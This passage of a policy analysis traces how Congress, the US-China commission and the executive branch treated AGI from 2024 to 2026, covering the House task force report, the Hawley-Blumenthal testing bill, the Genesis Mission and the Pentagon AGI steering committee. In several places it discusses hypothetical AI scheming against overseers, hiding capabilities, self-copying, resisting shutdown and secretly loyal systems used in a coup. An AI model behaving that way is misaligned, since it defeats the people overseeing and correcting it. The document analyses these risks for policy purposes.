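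Another good reply is that if China would attack a government data centre because of what the AI inside might do, it has much the same reason to attack a private one. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large companies were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own. The government might also defend its data centres better than companies would defend theirs.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about their survival, then the United States has a reason to build it first, but China has an equally strong reason to prevent that. Aschenbrenner's project therefore becomes more dangerous the stronger his argument about military advantage is.

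Katzke and Futerman called the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears the other will. They concluded that the two countries could cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues were much less hopeful about a pause, because neither side could verify that the other was keeping its word. If someone finds a reliable way to check what happens in a data centre, the argument for racing becomes much weaker.

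### Too much power in one place

Forethought was very uncertain, but its best guess was that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies employ people who can recognise misconduct at a rival laboratory and have a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI. A single project would have no competitors of this kind and would probably be closer to the president than any one of several companies.

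The most extreme danger is a coup. Someone might secretly train the AI to be loyal to a few people, and without rival laboratories, fewer experts outside the project could find out. According to Forethought, a small group could use such a system to seize permanent control.

Aschenbrenner answered that private laboratories also concentrate power, in the hands of people nobody elected. The American military could already seize power, but the country's institutions have prevented this. He thought private laboratories would be more dangerous, because a chief executive planning a coup would not need the cooperation of employees whom AI had already replaced.

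The point about chief executives is fair, but it applies equally to presidents. Officers can refuse an illegal order, and that protection disappears if AI does their jobs. The government could reduce the danger by limiting the project's powers. Forethought suggested that a central project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share near-frontier models with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. But the government could later abandon this arrangement, whereas a company can't end competition simply by deciding to.

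The commission had asked for contracts with more than one AI company, so it may not have wanted a merger. Forethought argued that national security did not make a merger inevitable, because the government could work with several companies through defence contracts and partnerships.

### Does it matter when AGI arrives?

The argument for pooling chips depends most on AGI being near. Berg and Ho assumed that chips lose all their value over four years, so chips bought in 2027 would be worth nothing by 2031. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. A government that expects AGI around then has no reason to collect chips for it now. Rendall and colleagues add that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years.

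A first-mover advantage could be just as large in 2047 as in 2030, but with the later date governments would have much longer to negotiate and find out what their rivals were doing. The threat of sabotage also depends on timing, because China has little reason to attack a project it thinks is decades from success.

Security against theft is worth paying for no matter when AGI arrives, since foreign governments may want to steal the models that exist now. The danger of concentrated power depends on how much AGI can do when it arrives, not on the date. Something as vague as AGI is harder to buy the further off it is. A contractor that expects AGI in two years may at least have a design to show, but one that expects it in twenty can offer the Pentagon little more than a research plan.

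## December 2024: the House task force report and the bills that lapsed

On 17 December 2024, four weeks after the US-China commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, a task force of 24 members of the House of Representatives published a report on AI. The report has more than 250 pages, compared with 31 for the Senate roadmap, and makes 89 recommendations. In the pre-publication copy, AGI appears neither in the glossary nor in the list of 15 subjects that the members left for future work.

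### Who took part

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries of New York, launched the task force in February 2024. They appointed twelve members from each party, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as chair and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) quoted Lieu as saying that the members held a "wide spectrum of political views". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, called AI "a bright spot of good faith cooperation between the parties".

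Obernolte knew more about the technology than most legislators. He had run a video game company for 30 years and, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, was the only member of Congress with a master's degree in AI. His colleagues would have had good reason to listen if he had thought AGI was imminent.

Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) reported that the members met more than 100 experts. Guests at their roundtables included Altman of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. The guest list doesn't show what the guests said about timelines, but the members almost certainly knew that some people expected AGI soon.

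In November, Obernolte said he was "cautiously optimistic" that the task force's report would be "the furthest thinking document on AI" the legislative branch had produced (WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI*, 2024). It probably was in breadth, but the four senators had already gone further on AGI in May, when they asked committees for a definition, an estimate of its likelihood and a policy.

### Where AGI could have appeared

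Kudrin and colleagues summarised all 15 chapters of the report without describing any finding or recommendation about AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. A summary can easily omit a passing reference, but it would be strange to leave out a recommendation on a subject that the US-China commission had just put first among its own recommendations. Several chapters deal with questions where believing AGI was near would have made a difference.

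The clearest example is the chapter on education and the workforce. The task force predicted that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would augment most jobs rather than replace them. It also estimated that 40 per cent of American workers would need new skills within three years. A member who expected AGI in OpenAI's sense soon would have found the prediction about jobs hard to accept. That prediction is the closest thing to an AGI forecast in the chapters that Kudrin and colleagues describe, though it covers only generative AI and has no end date.

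The recommendations in that chapter also assume that human skills will stay valuable for a long time. The members wanted schools to teach AI literacy and wanted more support for science and mathematics. A child who starts school in 2025 will finish in about 2038. Teaching mathematics is worthwhile whatever happens to AI, but somebody who thought machines might do most jobs by 2030 would probably also have wanted a plan for that possibility. The Senate roadmap had at least called for a policy on general-purpose systems that displace people.

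In the national security chapter, the members shared the US-China commission's worry about China but proposed something much more modest. They reported that China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and citations, and that its lower standards for using AI as a weapon raised "grave concerns". They responded by recommending closer congressional oversight and more AI training at the Defense Department. They also stressed that the armed forces must be able to use AI in places where an enemy is trying to stop them, which is a requirement for equipment and not for AGI. (Counts of patents and papers measure how much research a country produces. They say little about who has the best models, and the commission's own evidence suggested that China was behind there.)

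The research chapter is more relevant to concerns about AGI. The members wanted the government to support research into evaluation, the testing of what AI systems can do and how they fail. Toner had told senators in September that researchers had no agreed way to measure progress towards AGI, and better tests would help with that as well as with ordinary products. But the members need not have had AGI in mind, since hospitals and banks also need reliable tests.

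Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were a harder problem for the task force. Its members recognised that publishing weights helps researchers and small firms, but also criminals and foreign adversaries. They recommended no restrictions but left open the possibility of adding them later. This may have been reasonable for the models of 2024, but it works less well for a model that turns out to be very dangerous, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Russell's proposed recalls and kill switches would not affect those copies.

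The report also has an appendix on the difficulty of defining AI. The members were struggling with that broader term, which may have made them less eager to take on AGI, a more disputed one.

### One sector and one step at a time

The task force based its advice on seven principles. According to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024), the two main ones about regulation were that Congress should regulate AI sector by sector and that it should do so incrementally.

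Under the first, whoever already regulates an activity would regulate the AI used in it. The FDA, which already reviews medical devices, would oversee software that reads X-rays. Banking regulators, who already enforce rules against discrimination, would oversee software that decides who gets a mortgage. Congress would check whether existing law covers the possible harm, make sure the regulator has enough money and expertise, and pass a new law only if it finds a gap. The members also proposed asking whether a problem is new or an old one in a new form. They accepted that some risks were "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist".

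Regulating AI sector by sector works well when a system has one job. But a single system might read X-rays for a hospital, approve mortgages for a bank and write code for its developer's next model. The FDA can check the X-ray readings and the banking regulators can check the mortgages, but no agency is responsible for the code, which may be the most dangerous of the three if Bengio and Russell were right about loss of control. The precision regulation IBM proposed in May 2023 had the same weakness. Altman's licensing agency would have avoided it by regulating the model itself, whatever people used it for.

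Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, made a related complaint in Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). She called the approach "ex-post", meaning that regulators would step in mainly after a product had caused harm, and said this was not enough for AI safety. She wanted basic safeguards and transparency requirements early in development. Her examples concerned harm to ordinary users, but the objection is stronger for AGI. Regulators can learn from a biased mortgage system and correct it, but people may have no chance to do the same with a system they cannot stop.

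The case for the incremental principle is that Congress knows little about AI and could easily pass a bad law. Obernolte held this view before the task force existed. When technology leaders were calling for a halt to AI development, he told Fox News that it made no sense to regulate until Congress knew exactly which dangers it was trying to avoid. "We have to [be] very explicit about what our goals are", he said. The argument has some merit, since a bad law can be hard to repeal.

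But whether Congress can safely go step by step depends on how far away AGI is. Each Congress lasts two years. If AGI is twenty years away, at the far end of the range Bengio gave senators in 2023, ten Congresses can each correct the mistakes of the last. If it is three years away, which Saunders thought plausible but unlikely, there is time for one complete Congress and half of another. People who adopt an incremental policy are therefore betting, in effect, that AGI is far enough away to leave time for corrections, even if they never discuss timelines.

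### Why the members left AGI out

The members may have left AGI out of the report because they doubted it would come soon. Or it may have been too contentious for 24 politicians from two parties, who kept to what they could all accept.

The need for agreement probably shaped the report. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, called it "consensus-driven". According to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024), the members decided not to name specific bills because disagreements over language had made doing so counterproductive. Members generally agreed that Congress should address harms such as bias, but they did not agree on how.

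However, the members did cover some subjects on which they disagreed. In the chapter on whether federal law should override state AI laws, they ended by recommending a study. In the one on intellectual property, they explicitly hesitated to recommend legislation while so many lawsuits were pending. On open models, they described both sides and put off the decision. They usually wrote a cautious chapter when they could not agree, and they could have treated AGI with similar caution, as the senators had in May with a few sentences about uncertainty.

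They also had an appendix for subjects they had not explored. Courtney Radsch, the director of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, was surprised to find antitrust and competition policy there and not in the main text. AGI would have fitted easily as a sixteenth entry, and it is hard to see which member would have refused to sign a report because of it. (State laws and copyright lawsuits did have one advantage over AGI in the competition for space, which is that they already existed.)

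I think the need for consensus explains why the recommendations are vague but not why AGI is missing. The members as a group probably did not think AGI needed their attention yet. They could have held that view without thinking AGI was far away, since even somebody who expected it in ten years could hold it.

Obernolte's explanation of why the report named no bills fits this. He said that the members did not need to agree on everything immediately and that "we've got some runway" to work through their differences. He was talking about disagreements over legislation, not forecasting AGI. Still, a chairman who took Saunders's three-year timeline seriously would have had reason to worry about how much time Congress had. Amodei had told senators in July 2023 that Congress should aim to have restraints on AI in place by 2025 or 2026.

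Obernolte also told WTOP that decades of science fiction had "informed or misinformed" many people's impressions of AI. He may have meant that AGI was a fantasy, as Dally may have meant in 2023, or only that people imagine robots with guns. But he told The Ripon Society that it had "never been clear to people before just how disruptive AI is going to be". In 2026 he was still saying that AI would displace many workers, which he called "something we know to be true", though he thought people should discuss this rather than panic (Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI’s impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*). He seems to have expected great changes that Congress would have time to manage.

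Lieu is harder to fit into the first explanation. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The statement gives no date for AGI, but a member who signed it can't have considered the subject absurd. His comment on the task force's report was much more conventional. He said it laid a foundation for American leadership in AI innovation and for "appropriate guardrails". Perhaps he compromised on advanced AI to keep the group together, or perhaps he thought other subjects were readier for legislation.

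The members also had to consider who would read the report. Republicans were about to control the House, the Senate and the White House. The incoming vice president, JD Vance, had warned against "preemptive overregulation", and David Sacks, whom Trump had chosen to oversee AI policy, had long argued for less regulation. The task force met Trump's transition team the week before publication, and Obernolte said it would meet Sacks and Johnson on the day the report came out. A chapter on the dangers of AGI might have made it harder to win support for the other recommendations.

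### How outsiders read it

Groups with very different views found something to like in the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), welcomed the sector-specific approach, which was the Chamber's own policy. Alliance for the Future, in *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, praised the findings on open models and small businesses.

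Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, praised the task force for "rejecting alarmist 'AI doom' scenarios" and for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative risks. He may have read too much into the report. Kudrin and colleagues report that similar language about demonstrable and speculative harms appears in the chapter on synthetic content, where it is a warning against exaggerating the danger of deepfakes rather than a judgement about AGI. The members may also have left catastrophic scenarios out of the report without rejecting them.

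Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which worked to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, called the report a "critical step forward". He welcomed its support for standards, evaluations and research, and quoted the members' acknowledgement that some risks were truly new. His organisation added in its press release that "more work will be needed to develop appropriate laws" (Center for AI Policy). A small advocacy group has good reasons to be polite to members whose help it will need next year, so his praise doesn't show that he was satisfied. But he and Chilson could both claim the report for their side because the members wrote so little about the issue that divides them.

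Most of the criticism that Iyer and Hendrix collected was about present harms, as it had been with the Senate roadmap. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the members had described many harms, including bias and lost jobs, but done little about them, and she found the report "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption and acceleration". Alex Ault, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, warned Congress against signing "blank checks" for AI development while Black people and other communities of color were harmed. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, called the lack of data privacy "the real 'x-risk'" (existential risk), referring to surveillance and to disinformation aimed at individuals.

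The admirers of the report whom Iyer and Hendrix quoted disagreed about how much it settled. Daniel Castro of ITIF thought it made clear what needed rules, which agencies should write them, and how. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also liked its general approach, but said that it "completely punts" on the biggest question, what to do about state laws. Thierer's view was more accurate, since the report recommended studying several kinds of federal override without choosing one.

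Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, wrote that a year earlier there had been "some promise of bipartisan consensus" on the most serious risks of unchecked AI. She wrote that Congress had mostly failed to act since then and that the next Congress should legislate.

### The bills it did not name

Axios identified four existing bills that would have put the task force's ideas into practice. Obernolte was a sponsor of two of them.

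| Bill | Sponsors | What it would have done | Designed for AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Yvette Clarke | Made companies report assessments of bias to the Federal Trade Commission | No |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | Obernolte and Lieu | Encouraged researchers and entrepreneurs to solve problems in fields such as health and national security | No |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Deborah Ross and Obernolte | Made the government's standards agency keep its databases up to date with AI | No |
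| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act | Senator Ed Markey | Set up voluntary reporting of AI's environmental footprint and required a government study | No |

The incident-reporting bill is the most relevant to AGI. If an advanced system copied itself or deceived its developers, a good incident database would help other laboratories and the government learn from it. But the bill would not have stopped anyone from building such a system, and it would have helped only if someone noticed the incident and survived to report it.

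Axios chose these bills because they matched recommendations in the report, so they are not a fair sample of what members had proposed. A bill about extreme risks would have been left out, however serious its sponsors were. The four bills do show the kind of legislation the task force's advice favored, and its chairman put his name to two of them. A bill ranks above a report on the scale of seriousness set out earlier, but these bills show concern about AI in general, not AGI.

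None of the four became law, but that is very weak evidence of what members think of AI, because even popular bills can fail for procedural reasons. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, gave an example at the press conference. He had championed legislation to give visas to international students in science and engineering. He said it had "overwhelming bipartisan support", but disputes over which committee had jurisdiction kept getting in the way. Every year he and his allies tried and failed to "sneak it into these big packages" at the last minute.

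Republicans had little reason to compromise on AI legislation in December because they were due to take full control in January. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* noted that only a few legislative days were left and that quick action was unlikely. "We have been very vocal in the belief that something needs to be done", Obernolte told NOTUS.

Congress did pass one large bill with AI provisions that week, the annual defence authorization act. Brennan complained that it had gone swiftly through both chambers "filled with troubling provisions to accelerate AI adoption" across the Defense Department. She objected to the military's use of AI and to the growing role of private companies in it. The act was the obvious bill to include the US-China commission's AGI programme in, but the commission had published its proposal only four weeks earlier, which left very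 little time to add something so large.

### The money

The task force wanted regulators to have the resources to supervise AI in their own sectors. On the day it published the report, Congress was preparing a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps the government open when members have not agreed on a full budget. Such a law normally holds spending at about the previous year's level and bars agencies from starting new programmes. Axios reported that this one would keep important technology agencies underfunded until Congress finished the budget for fiscal year 2025.

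Several leading Republicans called for more resources. Obernolte agreed that the task force's recommendation included money, but added that "many of these departments have the resources that they need already". He also thought AI could save money by streamlining government work, so he saw no necessary conflict with the spending cuts the Trump administration was planning.

According to the report, the government spent $2.9 billion on AI research and development in 2023, far short of Congress's earlier ambitions. The 2021 commission's schedule, which the four senators had endorsed in May, called for $8 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $32 billion in 2026. The figures may not be directly comparable, since the commission's excluded defence, but at face value they imply nearly tripling the budget in one year and multiplying it by eleven in three. A continuing resolution would provide neither increase,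 and would also have been a poor start for a government AGI programme.

The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and its unfinished bills lapsed. Anyone reviving one would have to reintroduce it and find new support. Jeffries had said he hoped the report would be "instructive for enlightened legislative action" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024)), but the task force had finished its work, and in December Obernolte was still discussing with Johnson whether it would continue.

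## 2025 and 2026: what the next Congress did about AGI

The 119th Congress convened on 3 January 2025, less than two months after the US-China commission called for a race to AGI. By early December 2026 there was no sign that Congress had authorized or funded such a programme. It did write AGI into law in December 2025, but only to require the Pentagon to set up a committee to study it. The most ambitious bill on the subject, from Hawley and Blumenthal, proposed testing the most powerful AI systems.

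### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2024 Blumenthal hoped to have bill text "very, very shortly", but he and Hawley did not introduce the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* until 29 September 2025. The bill proposed a testing programme at the Energy Department, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Senator Hawley's office argued for the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), saying that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported".

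The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the computation behind GPT-4 on the figures Berg and Ho used. The developer of such a system would have to join the programme and give the department whatever it asked for, including the code, training data and weights. No one could release a system without meeting these requirements. The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation. The four technology companies that planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 would together spend about $2 billion a day, so the minimum fine would do little to deter them, though a court could set a higher one.

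The department would have 90 days to start the programme. Testers would attack each system as a skilled criminal might, and collect data on how likely it was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, an adversary using the system as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. It also covers "scheming", when an AI system deceives the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it can do. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary of energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent regulation, then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

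The bill would require developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. If testers found that a model could copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, they would report it, but the company could still release the model the next day. The licensing agency Altman proposed and the licensing body in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework could both have refused permission. The bill doesn't create a licensing system, though the secretary might later recommend one to Congress. Its ban on release also applies only when a system leaves its developer's custody, so a company that cooperated with the department could keep using a dangerous model on its own premises.

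The sponsors' stated purpose was to give Congress evidence for later rules. This makes sense if Toner was right that there was no agreed way to measure progress towards AGI, because a licensing agency without good tests would have little basis for its decisions. It makes less sense if AGI is very close, because a plan would reach Congress about a year after enactment, and Congress would then have to pass another law before anyone could stop anything.

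The bill does much of what the Senate roadmap called for unnamed committees to do in May 2024. It defines AGI and requires an assessment of its likelihood and risks, along with policy options based on the results. It also assigns this work to the secretary and sets a deadline. If Congress had enacted the bill on the day it was introduced, the secretary's plan would have been due on 24 September 2026.

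### What the bill means by superintelligence

Hawley and Blumenthal used the term "artificial superintelligence", but their definition is closer to AGI. An AI system would qualify if it had, or could easily be given, three characteristics: it can work by itself for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and it might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A system no more intelligent than an ordinary office worker could meet all three, whereas superintelligence normally means something far more capable.

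Confusion about the definition does much less harm here than in the commission's recommendation, where contractors' payments would have depended on it. The bill triggers nothing automatically when a system becomes superintelligent. The definition only determines what the department must study and report, and for that purpose a definition that is too broad is probably better than one that is too narrow.

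The definition of loss of control is harder to defend. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. One is subverting "oversight or shutdown mechanisms", which Bengio and Russell had warned about. Another is behaving contrary to instructions. Read literally, that includes a newspaper's AI system writing a 230-word summary when told to stay under 200 words. The programme would measure how likely such incidents are, so the likelihood would be close to 100 per cent for almost every system unless the testers separated the trivial cases from the serious ones.

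Two of the department's duties are remarkable for a bill whose lead sponsor is a conservative Republican. The programme would help Congress find out whether AI systems could pose "existential threats to humanity", and it would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The US-China commission had wanted to pay companies to win a race and had said little about how much control the government would get in return. Hawley and Blumenthal included nationalization only as an option in a report, but neither the Senate roadmap nor the commission's recommendation had mentioned it.

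### Support, objections and status

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's own views, called the bill an "exciting step" with a handful of small problems. For the author, the bill's main attraction was that it would give the country an institution that knew what was going on in AI. MIRI's chief executive had told senators in 2023 that the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI was extinction, and MIRI had wanted much more than the bill offered, an international agreement not to build such systems. But any government that signed one would also need inspectors who could tell what a model was capable of.

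A larger problem is that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would become outdated. Amodei had told senators in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about once a year. At that rate, after three years a company could get the same performance with an eighth of the computation, and its system would fall outside the law. Altman had warned Ossoff that regulators would have to keep adjusting such a limit. Under the bill, the secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Congress would therefore have to act each time the threshold needed to change, which giving the job to an agency was partly meant to avoid.

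The bill might also affect small companies, because its definition of "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system for commercial use. A start-up with ten employees that adapts a large open model to read medical records could face the same daily fine as the company that built the model. The department would also collect the weights of many leading models, which would make it an attractive target for Chinese spies. The bill provides for classified testing but sets no security standard for storing the weights.

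The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee rather than the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley and Blumenthal had held their hearings. In mid-2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed that referral, made the day the bill was introduced, as the latest action. The bill met the fourth sign of seriousness described earlier, since it turned a concern into duties and powers, but it had gone no further. It does show that the two senators had moved beyond asking witnesses about AGI. Hawley, whose nightmare in 2023 had been corporate control of AI, was now the lead sponsor of a bill that defines scheming by AI.

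### The Genesis Mission

Two months later the president borrowed the commission's comparison. Executive Order 14363, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), began a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order differs from the commission's proposal on almost every other point, including its goal.

| | Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Genesis Mission order, November 2025 |
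|---|---|---|
| Who would act | Congress | The president |
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China | Use AI to speed up scientific discovery |
| Mention of AGI | Named and defined | None |
| Lead agency | None named | Energy Department |
| Money | New funding from Congress, no amount given | Whatever appropriations are available |
| Role of companies | Broad multiyear contracts | Research partnerships and similar agreements |
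| Priority for supplies | The Pentagon's highest rating, DX | None |
| Deadlines | None | Several, with a first demonstration due in 270 days |
| Security | No conditions | Vetting of users, cybersecurity and export-control rules |

Under the order, the Energy Department would build a computing platform that combines its supercomputers, commercial cloud services and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train AI models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The department had to propose at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, then try to show the platform working on at least one of them by 21 August 2026.

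Someone who wants a government AGI project could call this a start. Aschenbrenner had argued that AI able to do AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence, and an agent that automates chemistry experiments might have some of the skills that AI research requires. But the order measures success by scientific advances, publications and prototypes. The Department of Energy (2025) announced that the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering "within a decade". Anyone who expected machines to do most scientists' jobs by 2030 would surely have hoped for more than a doubling by 2035.

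The order could not have carried out the commission's proposal, because a president cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. Congress did not have to vote on the order, and the annual progress reports go to the president. If the Hawley-Blumenthal bill passed, the department in charge of accelerating AI in science would also have the awkward job of testing AI for the danger that it might escape human control.

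### The steering committee becomes law

The defence act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. In a legal commentary, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, many of them meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI. One provision was about AGI. House and Senate negotiators released their compromise text on 7 December 2025, and DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the text would require Pentagon leaders to look at the military implications of AGI. The act became law on 18 December as Public Law 119-60. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) later summarised its provisions.

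AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text of the provision under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The provision ordered the secretary of defence to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, and the other members include the second-in-command of each armed service and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The committee must meet at least every three months.

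Its members must form a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve" AGI. They must study which technologies might lead to AGI over several time horizons, and whether America's adversaries are pursuing it. They must also write a strategy for adopting such systems, with guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making and an assessment of whether people could override the systems. They must plan defences against an adversary's AGI as well.

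The Senate roadmap had asked how likely AGI was without specifying a time period. Asking for several time horizons is a clear improvement, since the Pentagon would prepare differently for AGI it expected in three years than for AGI it expected in twenty. The duty to assess adversaries is also sensible, because the US-China commission had recommended a race without publishing any evidence that China was racing.

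The law defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", not AGI. Toner would probably not mind, since officials can prepare for very capable AI without agreeing on what to call it. But two members could disagree about whether China is pursuing AGI only because they define it differently. The law also doesn't require any scientists from outside the Pentagon, though the secretary may add people from innovation centres and other parts of the department. The officials it names have many other jobs, and most are members because of their rank.

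A stand-alone bill would have created the same kind of body, with the same deadline, under the name "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The enacted version dropped AGI from the committee's name but kept it among its duties. The new name may have made the committee easier to accept for members who thought AGI was science fiction, or the negotiators may have wanted it to cover more than AGI.

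Enactment is the strongest sign of seriousness in the ranking set out earlier, but it is weaker evidence here. The defence bill was more than 3,000 pages long, according to MeriTalk, and members voted on all of it at once, so few can have decided how to vote because of section 1535. Advocates paid more attention to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, included the committee in its *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The section binds only the Pentagon, not the companies trying to build AGI, and gives the committee no money of its own.

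It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends at the end of that year. If the Pentagon set it up on the last day allowed and it meets only as often as the law requires, it will have met about three times before the report is due.

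The same act addressed the theft and sabotage of advanced AI by foreign states, a danger the US-China commission had left out of its AGI recommendation. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to develop guidance on protecting against both, as Lawfare explained. The guidance is not binding, so a company with poor security could ignore it, but it would help a company that wants to protect its models and does not know what a foreign intelligence service can do.

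### A Pentagon project, if the Pentagon wants one

The proposal closest to the commission's came in June 2026, as the House prepared the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The officer's many duties would include assessing the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI.

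Nineteen months after the commission recommended such a programme, Harrigan, who took AGI very seriously, was still asking whether it was a good idea. This is fairly good evidence that Congress had not adopted the recommendation. His amendment is also better than the commission's proposal, which named no lead agency and left out security. The study he proposed would cover the chain of command, the project's size and location, the staff and resources it would need, protection against Chinese spies, emergency plans and the geopolitical consequences. The study could conclude that the Pentagon should not undertake the project.

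Harrigan's amendment also addressed the commission's other gaps. A special team would monitor Chinese progress towards AGI and keep a classified database of military programmes and their likely timelines, the evidence Helberg would have needed to support his claim that China was racing. The team would also study how to reduce the dangers of the competition itself, which Hendrycks and colleagues had argued would provoke sabotage. Officials would hold war games about AGI crises and plan how to work with AI companies and the owners of large computing clusters during a crisis. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and staff would spend at least 90 days at a leading laboratory.

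He defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of domains, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, research and self-improvement. This is a higher standard than an ordinary person's ability, and it focuses on what makes AGI dangerous. The Pentagon would also have to divide AGI into tiers. This is practical because officials could prepare for a system that is superb at hacking and mediocre at everything else without arguing about whether it is really AGI.

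In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Foushee (2026), a Democrat also from North Carolina, asked for a review of "catastrophic and other significant risks" from the Pentagon's own use of advanced AI, starting with those that come from giving systems more autonomy. Harrigan was mostly worried about what China might steal or do with AGI. The two amendments are compatible, and a careful Pentagon would want both studies before it started to build anything.

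Neither amendment is much evidence of the rest of the House's views. Any member can file one, and Foushee's was number 1,143 on the Rules Committee's list. It is unclear whether either made it into the defence bill that the House passed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It lists a programme for reporting AI incidents at the Pentagon among the technology provisions but no AGI initiative, though a short news summary could easily have missed one.

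Some people hoped for AGI provisions in the Senate's version too. With Honor (2026), an organisation that supports veterans in public office, circulated a list of proposals in March. One would have added China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. Another would have made the chief AI officer responsible for dealing with threats from AGI, much as Harrigan later proposed. But on 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on its bill for reasons unrelated to AI, with Schumer citing military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending.

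The defence bills also suggest that the commission's request for broad contracting powers would have met some resistance. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that legislators worried the Pentagon had not used the flexible powers it already had. The Senate's version would restrict officials' travel until they met certain objectives, whereas Section 1535 has no such penalty for a late report.

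### The commission and the China committees move on

The US-China commission published its 2026 annual report on 18 November 2026. By then Schriver and Kuiken, the two commissioners who had defended the AGI programme to Axios, were its chair and vice chair. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations, ten of them key, and listed AI, chips and data security as the main subjects.

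The AI chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers China's attempt to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology from silicon wafers to model weights. Another chapter covers how China collects and uses data. No chapter title mentions AGI, but this is only weak evidence that the commissioners had lost interest, because in the 2024 technology chapter the term appeared only in the recommendation at the front.

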